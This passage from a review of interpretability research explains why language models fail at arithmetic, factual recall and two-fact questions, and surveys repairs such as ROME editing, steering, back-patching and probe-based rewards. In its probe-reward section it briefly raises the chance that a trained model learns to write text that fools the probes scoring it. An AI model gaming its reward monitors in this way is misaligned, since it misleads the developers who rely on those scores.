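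The constant λ sets the weight of the second part. Training now rewards the model for computing the running sum, even though the sum never appears in the text. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. Its attention patterns resemble those of the model trained with implicit chain of thought, but one of its heads attends to all the necessary digits at once.

This is one of the better examples of a diagnosis leading to a research repair. The researchers found that the failed model lacked a running sum, and training the model to compute it eliminated the failure. But the running sum comes from the ordinary method for long multiplication, so an engineer could have chosen it as a training target without examining any model. The researchers also didn't compare it with other intermediate values, which might have helped just as much.

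It is also unclear whether the diagnosis explains why GPT-4 solved only 13% of such problems, since GPT-4 is much larger and learned from general text. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% on multiplication after fine-tuning, so the obstacle can be overcome. They describe their added loss as specific to this task and leave a general version to later work.

### New embeddings and a built-in calculator

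Other repairs change how a model receives numbers. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which add a vector to each digit to mark its place within the number. Digits in the same column get the same vector, so the model can line them up more easily. Models trained on adding numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on adding 100-digit numbers.

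*FoNE* (2025), short for Fourier Number Embedding, builds the circles into the model from the start. It represents each number as a single token and gives each digit a cosine and a sine. On six-digit decimal addition, it reached 99% accuracy with 1/64 of the training data that ordinary embeddings needed. It perhaps has the most direct connection to interpretability of all these repairs, because the idea came from the circles that researchers had found in existing models. Like the Abacus experiments, though, the FoNE experiments used models trained specifically on arithmetic.

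A more drastic option is to bypass the model's own arithmetic. *IGC*, which stands for Integrated Gated Calculator, adds a calculator after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained component reads the two numbers and the operation from the activations. The calculator computes the exact result, and a second trained component writes it into the activations of the tokens that follow. Llama's original weights stay fixed. On problems with numbers of up to five digits, the calculator did much better than fine-tuning with the same number of extra weights:

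| Operation | Fine-tuning | Built-in calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

The calculator adds only 17 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and training it took only 10,000 examples. The developer must set the maximum length of the numbers it accepts in advance, and each training example used it only once. The experiments did not test it on word problems, where the model must first work out which calculation to do.

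### Written reasoning and code tools

None of these studies reports that a developer has adopted its repair in a released model. Developers have two other remedies, which help with many tasks besides arithmetic. A chain of thought lets a model write down partial products and carries, so later steps can read them from the text instead of the model computing everything before writing the first digit of the answer. A code tool does the calculation exactly, provided the model copies the numbers correctly and calls the right operation.

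It is unclear how much each remedy contributes to current chatbots' reliability. Bai and colleagues note that some proprietary models that can multiply long numbers may be using tools, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. A developer could measure each remedy's contribution by giving one model the same problems with no aids, with written reasoning only, and with code only. None of the studies above makes this comparison on a leading chatbot.

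Developers have less reason to repair a model's internal arithmetic once the model can run code, but *IGC* argues that the repair is still worthwhile. Written steps and tool calls take extra time, and developers usually add both after the main phase of training, when the model has already learned to guess at results. A calculator built in from the start of training could let the model use exact results while it learns other skills, though the paper leaves testing this to future work.

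## Wrong facts: failures to store, retrieve or use knowledge

A language model can get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact, usually because the training text rarely mentioned it. It can also store a fact but fail to retrieve it for a particular question, as in the invented example of the Flavian Amphitheatre. Or it can retrieve the fact but still write something else, even though a probe can read the fact from the activations.

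Each cause needs a different repair. A web search can supply a missing fact, but steering cannot, because the model has nothing to amplify. If the model answers a reworded question correctly, it has probably stored the fact. If no wording works and no probe finds the fact, it is probably missing, though that is hard to prove. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that draws a similar distinction inside the model. Early MLP layers may add too little information about a subject, or later layers may fail to extract the right part of it. "Questions that need two facts joined" covers other ways the model can fail when a question chains two facts.

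### Causal tracing on one sentence

Researchers use causal tracing to find the activations that carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. It is a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt, because the researchers produce the failing run by scrambling the subject's name. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle", it works like this:

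1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but put back one saved activation, and see how far the probability recovers.

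The researchers repeat the last step for every layer and position, and compute:

tracing effect = probability of "Seattle" with the activation restored − probability with noise only

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. These results support the account of recall in the first section. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers add the stored facts at the last token of the name, here "le".

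### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact at the place where tracing had found it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters one weight matrix in one MLP layer. An MLP layer contains two matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a memory. The vector that enters W is a key that identifies the subject, and the vector that leaves it is a value that holds facts about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME takes three steps:

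1. Find the key, k. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 different random openings and average the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name.
2. Find the new value, v. Search for an output vector that makes the model continue the sentence with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that only the location changes.
3. Change W so that k produces v:

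new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here v − Wk is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the keys that usually enter W, and using its inverse limits the disturbance to other stored facts. Multiplying the new W by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v.

Meng and colleagues ran 7,500 such edits on GPT-2 XL, each starting from the original model. They counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited fact. For similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, they counted how often the old answer had the higher probability.

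| Method | Edited sentence | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either changed the answers for similar subjects too or failed when the prompt was reworded, while ROME did well on both. But every inserted fact was false, so the experiment tested how well the methods could control the model's memory, not how well they could correct real errors. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a research tool because it edits one fact at a time and only in one direction. For example, editing the Space Needle's location does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

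*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that, in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME scored much lower on reversed and synonymous statements than on the edited sentence. It argues that ROME changes a link between particular words rather than what the model has learned about the subject.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

If a fact is stored in particular layers, editing those layers should work best. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, then used ROME to edit the same layers and recorded how much the probability of the new answer rose.

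The tracing effect at a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits, but edits within those layers still worked.

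A ceiling effect may exaggerate the first of these results. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the finding does not depend on ROME. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and replaced the task of inserting a false fact with others, such as erasing a fact or strengthening a true one. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation was still unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that closely copied its own procedure, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject's name.

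Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information travels during a run, whereas editing depends on where a change can override that information. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing also helped identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit, where ROME does work better on average.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a mechanism that could explain the mismatch. A rank-one edit can activate a normally dormant pathway through an MLP layer, which changes the answer whether or not the layer stores the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) extended the problem beyond facts in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They searched for the best possible edit at each location and found a case in which edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that researchers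 have found the cause of an error, unless equally strong edits elsewhere work less well.

One later result is somewhat more favourable to causal tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers of Gemma 3 to edit. On a demanding test of whether edits generalise, layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0%, against 70.9% for the last three layers. But the last layers are a weak baseline, since ROME had also done worst in GPT-J's last layer. Choosing layers separately for each input did slightly better than tracing, at 76.3%.

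### What repeated edits damage

A developer who wanted to correct a model's facts would need thousands of edits. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in sequence to Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit (a later method designed to protect unrelated knowledge) and two settings of LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. Three of the five listed combinations of model and method fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The standard test of whether the edits had worked gave a perfect score throughout.

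Anand estimated the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit need from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to two of the collapses. Other papers report similar damage, though they use it to promote rival methods. *FisherEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit and another editor, RECT, noticeably worsened performance on coding and science questions. In *ManiEdit* (2026), RECT and a third editor, AnyEdit, reduced accuracy on three language tasks to nearly zero after 100 edits. Guessing would score far higher on a task such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, so the edited models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

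Editing a model can make it worse at using evidence even when its score on a general knowledge test doesn't change. With the gentler LoRA setting, Qwen's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. Anand then asked about unedited facts and gave the model three documents, one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% with LoRA and 45.4% with MEMIT. A related test measured whether the model's confidence separated good choices from bad ones. On that test, LoRA did about 20 times as much harm as random weight changes of the same size as either MEMIT's or LoRA's.

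LoRA does not rely on any theory of where facts are stored, so editing the wrong place cannot be the only cause of the damage. The damage is also not inevitable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports no loss on six general benchmarks after using a version of MEMIT on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

### When a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

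If a model has not stored a fact, the best it can do without help is to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the mechanism that determines whether Google's Gemma 2 models answer or decline. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched for SAE features that were active on the last token of names in one group but not the other.

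The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another, the "unknown" feature, responded to the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The features came from the base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot, but they also affected the chat version. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

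Some attention heads retrieve facts by copying them from a name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to well-known names.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. A question about Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress these default features and allow an answer. Claude declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, because the name doesn't activate the "known entity" features. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess.

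The same thing can happen without intervention when Claude recognises a name but has stored little else about the person. On this account, the familiar name suppresses the default as if the requested fact were available, and Claude makes up a plausible answer.

The evidence that unfamiliar names cause refusals is stronger than the evidence that familiar ones cause hallucinations. In Ferrando's experiment, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, which is a large disturbance. Neither study measured what share of ordinary hallucinations the mechanism explains.

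Strengthening the "unknown" feature does not yet provide a useful repair, because it makes the model decline questions about famous people too. A useful repair would have to depend on the particular fact requested, since a model may have stored an athlete's sport but not the athlete's birthplace. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature, active just before the answer, that reflects uncertainty more generally. Its activation was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one about 73% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable for deciding when a chatbot should decline to answer.

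### Four attempts to use what a probe can read

Basu and colleagues studied the remaining cause, knowledge that is present but does not reach the answer. Their probe separated hazardous patient cases from benign ones far better than Qwen 2.5 7B did in its answers, although, as the first section explained, their comparison overstates the gap. They tried to close it with four methods on the same 400 cases:

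| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections undone |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along an average difference, Qwen layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering along an average difference, Qwen layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

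Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is designed to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Almost all of the concept activations (99.92%) were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Basu and colleagues infer that most information bypasses these concepts, so changing them has little targeted effect, even though the design should make the model easy to correct.

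For the SAE, they propose that later layers compensated for the change. But it is odd that the intervention flipped no answers, since adding a random direction to Qwen's activations at low strength flipped 14. The SAE intervention may have barely changed the activations.

The last two methods in the table are nearly the same: both add the average difference between detected and missed hazards to the last token's activation, but at adjacent layers. Disturbing the model probably doesn't fully explain their success at high strength. At half the strength of the best setting, steering corrected ten more cases than it undid, whereas a random direction corrected three and undid nine. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at full strength.

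The best result is not yet a research repair. The researchers computed the steering direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it may work less well on new cases. The comparison also leaves out the benign cases. A direction that simply made Qwen call more cases urgent would also correct missed hazards, but it would cause false alarms on benign ones.

Some of the flips could be due to a difference in sampling method. Qwen's original answers came from random sampling, but its steered answers always used the most probable token. If the researchers compared these two sets directly, some answers would have changed without any steering. That would fit the results at low strength, where patching, steering and the random direction each corrected exactly as many answers as it made wrong.

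It is also unclear whether Qwen retrieved the knowledge and then failed to use it. The probe used activations averaged over every token of the case description, while the steering changed activations only at the last token, from which the model begins its answer. Signs of a hazard might be present at the earlier tokens but never reach the last one, which would be a failure of retrieval. Patching activations from the earlier tokens into the last one would help distinguish this from a failure to use retrieved knowledge.

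Basu and colleagues suggest that such a probe could also flag risky cases for human review or guide further training, which changes how the model produces its answers instead of adjusting it while it runs.

### Using a probe's verdict as a training reward

Researchers at Goodfire have tried the second idea on hallucinations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Checking every factual claim with a stronger model and a web search would make the reward expensive. Prasad and colleagues instead used probes on Gemma's own activations. (They call these readings "features", but they did not use an SAE.)

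The researchers began with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers, on subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers used the results to train one probe to find claims in a text and another to estimate whether each claim was false.

When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes, again trained on Gemini's judgments, score the retractions and the corrections. The reward is:

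reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance. The scoring probes also use activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained cannot earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, but Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that this had become a serious problem.

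The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, as judged by Gemini. For each flagged claim, it generated 32 possible responses and used the probes to choose one. The reduction had three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its own text made it more accurate afterwards | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolved false claims | 13 |

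Only the first part remains if a developer releases the trained model without the probes. The reduction was 31% when the system kept the corrections out of the running text. The untrained Gemma achieved a similar reduction when the probes flagged its claims and the system added Gemma's own corrections to the text. About half of the headline reduction therefore required no reinforcement learning.

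The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and Gemma fixed or properly retracted 58% of the ones they caught. With the probes off, the trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, so the gains did not come from saying less. MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other standard benchmarks changed by a point or less.

Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgment. They sampled 256 responses to each flagged claim from the original model, then selected the best using either the probes or Gemma's grades from 1 to 10. The responses selected with the probes succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. Some of this advantage may come from the probes' training labels, which were based on Gemini's searches and weren't used to train Gemma to grade.

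Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with web search. But the researchers did not train a model with Gemini's rewards, so they could not measure how much quality is lost by using the cheaper ones. They also did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on examples of corrected answers or admissions of ignorance. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

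### Search and training to abstain

Developers were training models to decline before researchers described the features involved. Ferrando and colleagues note that the Gemma 2 technical report attributes better factuality to examples that encourage refusals, and that Meta documented similar training for Llama 3.1. Anthropic writes that Claude had already been trained against hallucination, and that its researchers wanted to understand how that training worked. The later research helps explain why such training works, since the training appears to build on features that the base model already has.

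Using features as rewards would reverse that order, because the repair starts from the model's activations. So far it is an experiment on an open model, and Prasad and colleagues do not report that anyone has released a model trained this way.

Search can help without a diagnosis, because it puts the fact into the prompt whether the model never stored it or only failed to retrieve it. The developer can also update a document without changing the model's weights, which avoids the side effects of editing. However, the model may still not use the right document. In Anand's test, even the unedited Qwen answered only 59.2% of questions correctly, although the correct document was always among the three it received.

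## Questions that need two facts joined

A language model can know two facts and still fail a question that needs both. For example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" should continue with "Yoko Ono". The answer depends on two facts: John Lennon performed "Imagine", and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the question. Researchers call this a two-hop question. When a model answers one without writing down the bridge entity, they call it latent reasoning.

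The failure is common in small open models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B failed 420 (41%) of 1,029 two-hop questions whose halves it could answer separately. It failed 59% of questions that chain three or four facts.

### From "Imagine" to John Lennon to Yoko Ono

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the cause in six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and discarded those a model could still answer when part of the question was removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they compared the questions it answered correctly with those it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly.

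They used a technique from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) to find out which entity an activation encodes. It copies the activation into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. The prompt lists entries such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East" and ends with a placeholder, "x", which the activation replaces. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation probably encoded him. Patchscopes works better than the logit lens in early layers and can produce names several tokens long. However, the model keeps processing the activation after the copy, so it may add information that the activation did not contain.

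The results suggest that models answer in three stages:

1. Early layers work out, at the token "Imagine", that the performer is John Lennon.
2. Attention heads in the middle layers carry this information to the last token, "is".
3. Later layers look up Lennon's spouse there.

On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 9 of 32, on average, and the answer at about layer 14. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the early layers is not available in the later ones. The model can answer "The spouse of John Lennon is" because his name is in the prompt, where the early layers can use it. In the two-hop question, Lennon emerges only partway through the layers, perhaps after those that store the fact about his spouse.

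The evidence that the bridge entity, which links the two facts, emerges too late is mixed. On failed questions, it appeared three layers later than on correct ones in Llama 3 8B and about two layers later in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. The delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by giving the model a second chance to use its early layers. Their method, back-patching, works like this:

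1. Run the question and save the activation at one token, either "Imagine" or "is", from a later layer, such as layer 15.
2. Run the same question again, but at an earlier layer, such as layer 5, replace that token's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish and check the answer.

The layers in between now process information that includes the results of the first run. If one of them stores the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model can look it up.

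Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. But a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one. With that many attempts, some successes could be luck. A useful control would be making the same number of random changes of similar size and counting how often the right answer appears.

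The best pair also varies between questions, and a user who does not know the answer cannot tell which one to use. Back-patching preserved 100% of the answers that were already correct, but this was judged by the same generous rule, so it does not show that one fixed pair would be harmless. Biran and colleagues describe the method as an analysis tool that is not yet practical for answering questions.

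### A weak signal or a missing one

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the same questions to show that failures can arise in different ways. Sometimes a model fails one question but correctly answers another with the same bridge entity and final step. For example, it might fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" but correctly name the spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song. In other cases, it fails no matter how the question refers to Lennon.

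In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the bridge entity was readable at the last token in 60% of the occasional failures but only 18% of the consistent ones. Back-patching worked better on the occasional failures, while copying the activation from "Imagine" to "is" usually worked better on the consistent ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that in the occasional failures the bridge entity reaches the last token but is too weak to trigger the next step, while in the consistent failures it usually doesn't reach the last token at all.

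### Bridge or shortcut?

A model could also answer without the bridge entity. If "Imagine" often appears near Yoko Ono's name in the training text, the model might link the two directly.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether the bridge entity matters by removing it. They altered the last token's activation in Llama 2 7B so that the logit lens gave the bridge entity's tokens the lowest possible score. Doing this between layers 15 and 20 lowered the probability of the right answer, while removing random tokens had almost no effect.

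Yao and colleagues replaced the bridge entity instead. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they swapped France for China and checked whether the answer changed to the renminbi. These swaps succeeded 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A model that relied only on a direct link from the Eiffel Tower to the euro would not have changed its answer this way.

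Shortcuts do cause some errors. When Li and colleagues asked for the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, Llama 2 answered Italy instead of England. In a set of 200 examples, they classified 12% as this type of error and 36% as answers that stopped at the bridge entity, like naming John Lennon as the spouse.

Shortcuts that give the right answer are harder to detect. The filter in *Hopping Too Late* removed 10 to 14% of the questions, but it would miss a shortcut that depends on the question's full wording. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers removed the first fact.

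### The dispute over layer order

Liu and colleagues argue that models do not generally work through the facts in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two to four facts. Among the questions that Llama answered correctly and where both the final answer and the first bridge entity became readable, the answer became readable first in 37% of the two-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop ones. They call this layer-order inversion.

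One explanation is that a model recalls many related facts at once, each with some probability, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant ones. An answer can therefore appear at the last token before the model has identified every bridge entity. On this account, the model fails when it recalls the later facts too weakly or does not select the right one.

For two-hop questions, the averages still support the order that Biran and colleagues described, with the bridge entity becoming readable before the answer. In Llama, the bridge entity became readable at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10. Even on four-hop questions, the average order reversed only in Llama, where the answer became readable at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity still became readable about four layers before the answer.

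An answer that can be read from early layers may also have little influence on what the model writes. When Liu and colleagues corrupted early activations at the last few tokens, the effect was strong in GPT-J but much weaker in Llama, the model with the clearest inversion. Early-layer readings are also noisy, because Patchscopes sometimes produces a common country or city by chance. The inversion persisted after the researchers filtered out the least relevant readings, but this does not show that the model used the early answer.

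Back-patching cannot settle the dispute, because it would help under either account. Liu and colleagues interpret it as strengthening a recall that was too weak. The differences between the accounts matter more for repairs, because if a model combines several routes to an answer, strengthening one will correct only some of its failures.

### Repairs compared

Researchers have turned these findings into several repairs. Their results are not directly comparable, because they used different models, questions and measures:

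| Repair | Model | What the score measures | Comparison | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Vicuna 13B | 46 questions, any layer pair counts | 19.6%, no repair | 50.0% |
| CREME | Llama 2 7B | Rewordings of the edited question | 6.3%, no repair | 18.3% |
| Auto-Patching | Llama 2 7B | Two-hop questions, fixed layers | 18.5%, no repair | 23.6% |
| CaKE | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Multi-hop questions about edited facts | 27.6%, ordinary LoRA | 57.3% |

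Memory injection is the oldest of these ideas and is not in the table because its main results are changes in probability. *Memory Injections* (2023) paired prompts such as "The first president of the United States fought in the" with versions that name George Washington. The method adds a vector for the missing name to the output of an attention layer. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) reports that this raised the probability of the right next token in GPT-2 models by up to 424%, which would take a probability of 1% to only about 5%.

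In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, memory injection raised the right answer's probability by an average of 221% on the original question and 30% on rewordings. On unrelated questions, it raised the probability of the same answer by 2,672%, though from a base of only 0.3%. The method also requires someone to supply the bridge entity, and a user who already knows the entity, such as John Lennon, could put it in the question instead.

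Li and colleagues' method, CREME, has a similar requirement. In terms of the running example, they first copied parts of a run on "The spouse of John Lennon is" into a run on the two-hop question. Copying the attention output at the last token around layers 18 and 19 helped most. CREME then uses the same mathematics as ROME to change the output weights of attention layers in that region, so that the two-hop question produces the output of the simpler one. The edit also raised accuracy on other questions about the same bridge entity from 29.9% to 38.3%, but the model still answered more than four in five rewordings of the edited question incorrectly.

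The Patchscopes repair runs "the performer of Imagine" separately and inserts the activation at the end of "The spouse of", so the researchers have to know where to divide the question. They generated 1,104 questions, but Vicuna 13B could supply each fact on its own for only 46 of them, so the improvement from 19.6% to 50% is 14 more correct answers. As with back-patching, a question counted as correct if any pair of layers produced the right answer.

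Ghandeharioun and colleagues also report 35.71% for chain of thought, but that comparison is unreliable. No whole number of correct answers out of 46 gives 35.71%, so the score probably comes from a different number of questions. The model also had only 20 tokens for its reasoning and answer.

*Auto-Patching* (Jan, Tahory and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to divide the question or search for layers. The method always copies activations from layer 15 to layer 8, and a trained classifier chooses the tokens. The gain was about five percentage points, which is a better estimate of what back-patching can do when nobody knows the answer in advance. The classifier chose almost every token, so in effect the model ran layers 9 to 15 twice.

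### Turning the diagnosis into training data

CaKE changes how a model learns a new fact so that the model can use it in questions with more than one step. It addresses a weakness in knowledge editing. ROME and MEMIT edit early layers, while WISE edits later ones. Yao and colleagues found that ROME did better when the first step of a question needed the edited fact, and WISE did better when the second step did. This fits the idea that a fact stored at one depth is not available at another.

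Suppose a developer wants the model to learn that a person has become a citizen of Japan. CaKE trains the model on plain statements of the fact and on two kinds of puzzle. In the first, three people wear different colours, and the model has to identify the person in green before it can use the new fact to give their citizenship. In the second, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to use the new fact first to name the page that mentions the person's country. The training uses LoRA to update all the layers.

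On one benchmark of edited facts, CaKE answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 27.6% for LoRA trained on the plain facts and 11.5% for MEMIT. Scores on four general benchmarks changed by about one point or less. CaKE meets the conditions for a research repair better than the other methods, but it corrects failures on newly edited facts, not on facts the model learned in ordinary training.

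Some of CaKE's advantage over LoRA comes from learning the individual facts better. When the researchers asked about each step separately, CaKE scored 90.6% and LoRA 66.0%. In Llama 3 70B, both scored about 93% on separate steps, and CaKE's lead on multi-hop questions shrank from 30 points to 12. The remaining lead is better evidence that the puzzles teach the model to combine facts. Researchers could test the diagnosis itself by comparing the puzzles with an equal number of varied exercises that do not require the fact at different steps.

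### Writing "John Lennon" down

A chain of thought avoids most of the problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon performed Imagine", the name is part of the text, and every layer can use it from the first layer on. The model then only has to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". In the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, the model had already completed that simpler prompt correctly. They expect chain of thought to be far more effective than methods based on back-patching.

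Measured gains from chain of thought can be smaller. In the Auto-Patching experiment, it raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 18.5% to 27.4%. But Jan and colleagues do not appear to have checked whether the model knew both facts, and writing out the steps cannot supply a missing fact. The model may also write the wrong bridge entity.

Latent reasoning still matters when a model has to answer immediately, and it could make written reasoning more efficient. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that joins two facts in each written step could reason twice as deep in the same number of steps. The study trained models of several designs and asked them for one person's birth year, which they could find only through another person born in the same year. Most did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion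 training tokens, and it mostly disappeared even there when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

Larger models trained on more data may well do better, according to the study. The experiments above used models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results do not show how often today's leading models fail when they answer immediately.

### Models with repeated layers

A looped model passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If those layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, the model can look it up on the second pass, after identifying him on the first. This is similar to back-patching every token, except that the model trains with the repetition from the start.

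*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) traces the idea of reusing layers to work from 2019, before the diagnosis was made. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) used multi-hop questions to test whether reusing layers helps a model learn from fewer examples. Small models with more loops learned three-hop questions faster.

Other researchers have used looping to correct two-hop failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The model could answer new two-hop questions only if it had been trained to use the final fact as a second step. They argue that when a model learns a single fact, such as Lennon's marriage to Yoko Ono, the lower layers retrieve her name and the upper layers only pass it to the output. The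 upper layers therefore never learn to retrieve her name from an activation that represents Lennon.

The researchers then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97% on questions where only the final fact was unpractised, and to 84% on questions where both facts were. A Llama-style version trained on natural-language questions from Wikidata reached 74% on the first kind of question and 62% on the second.

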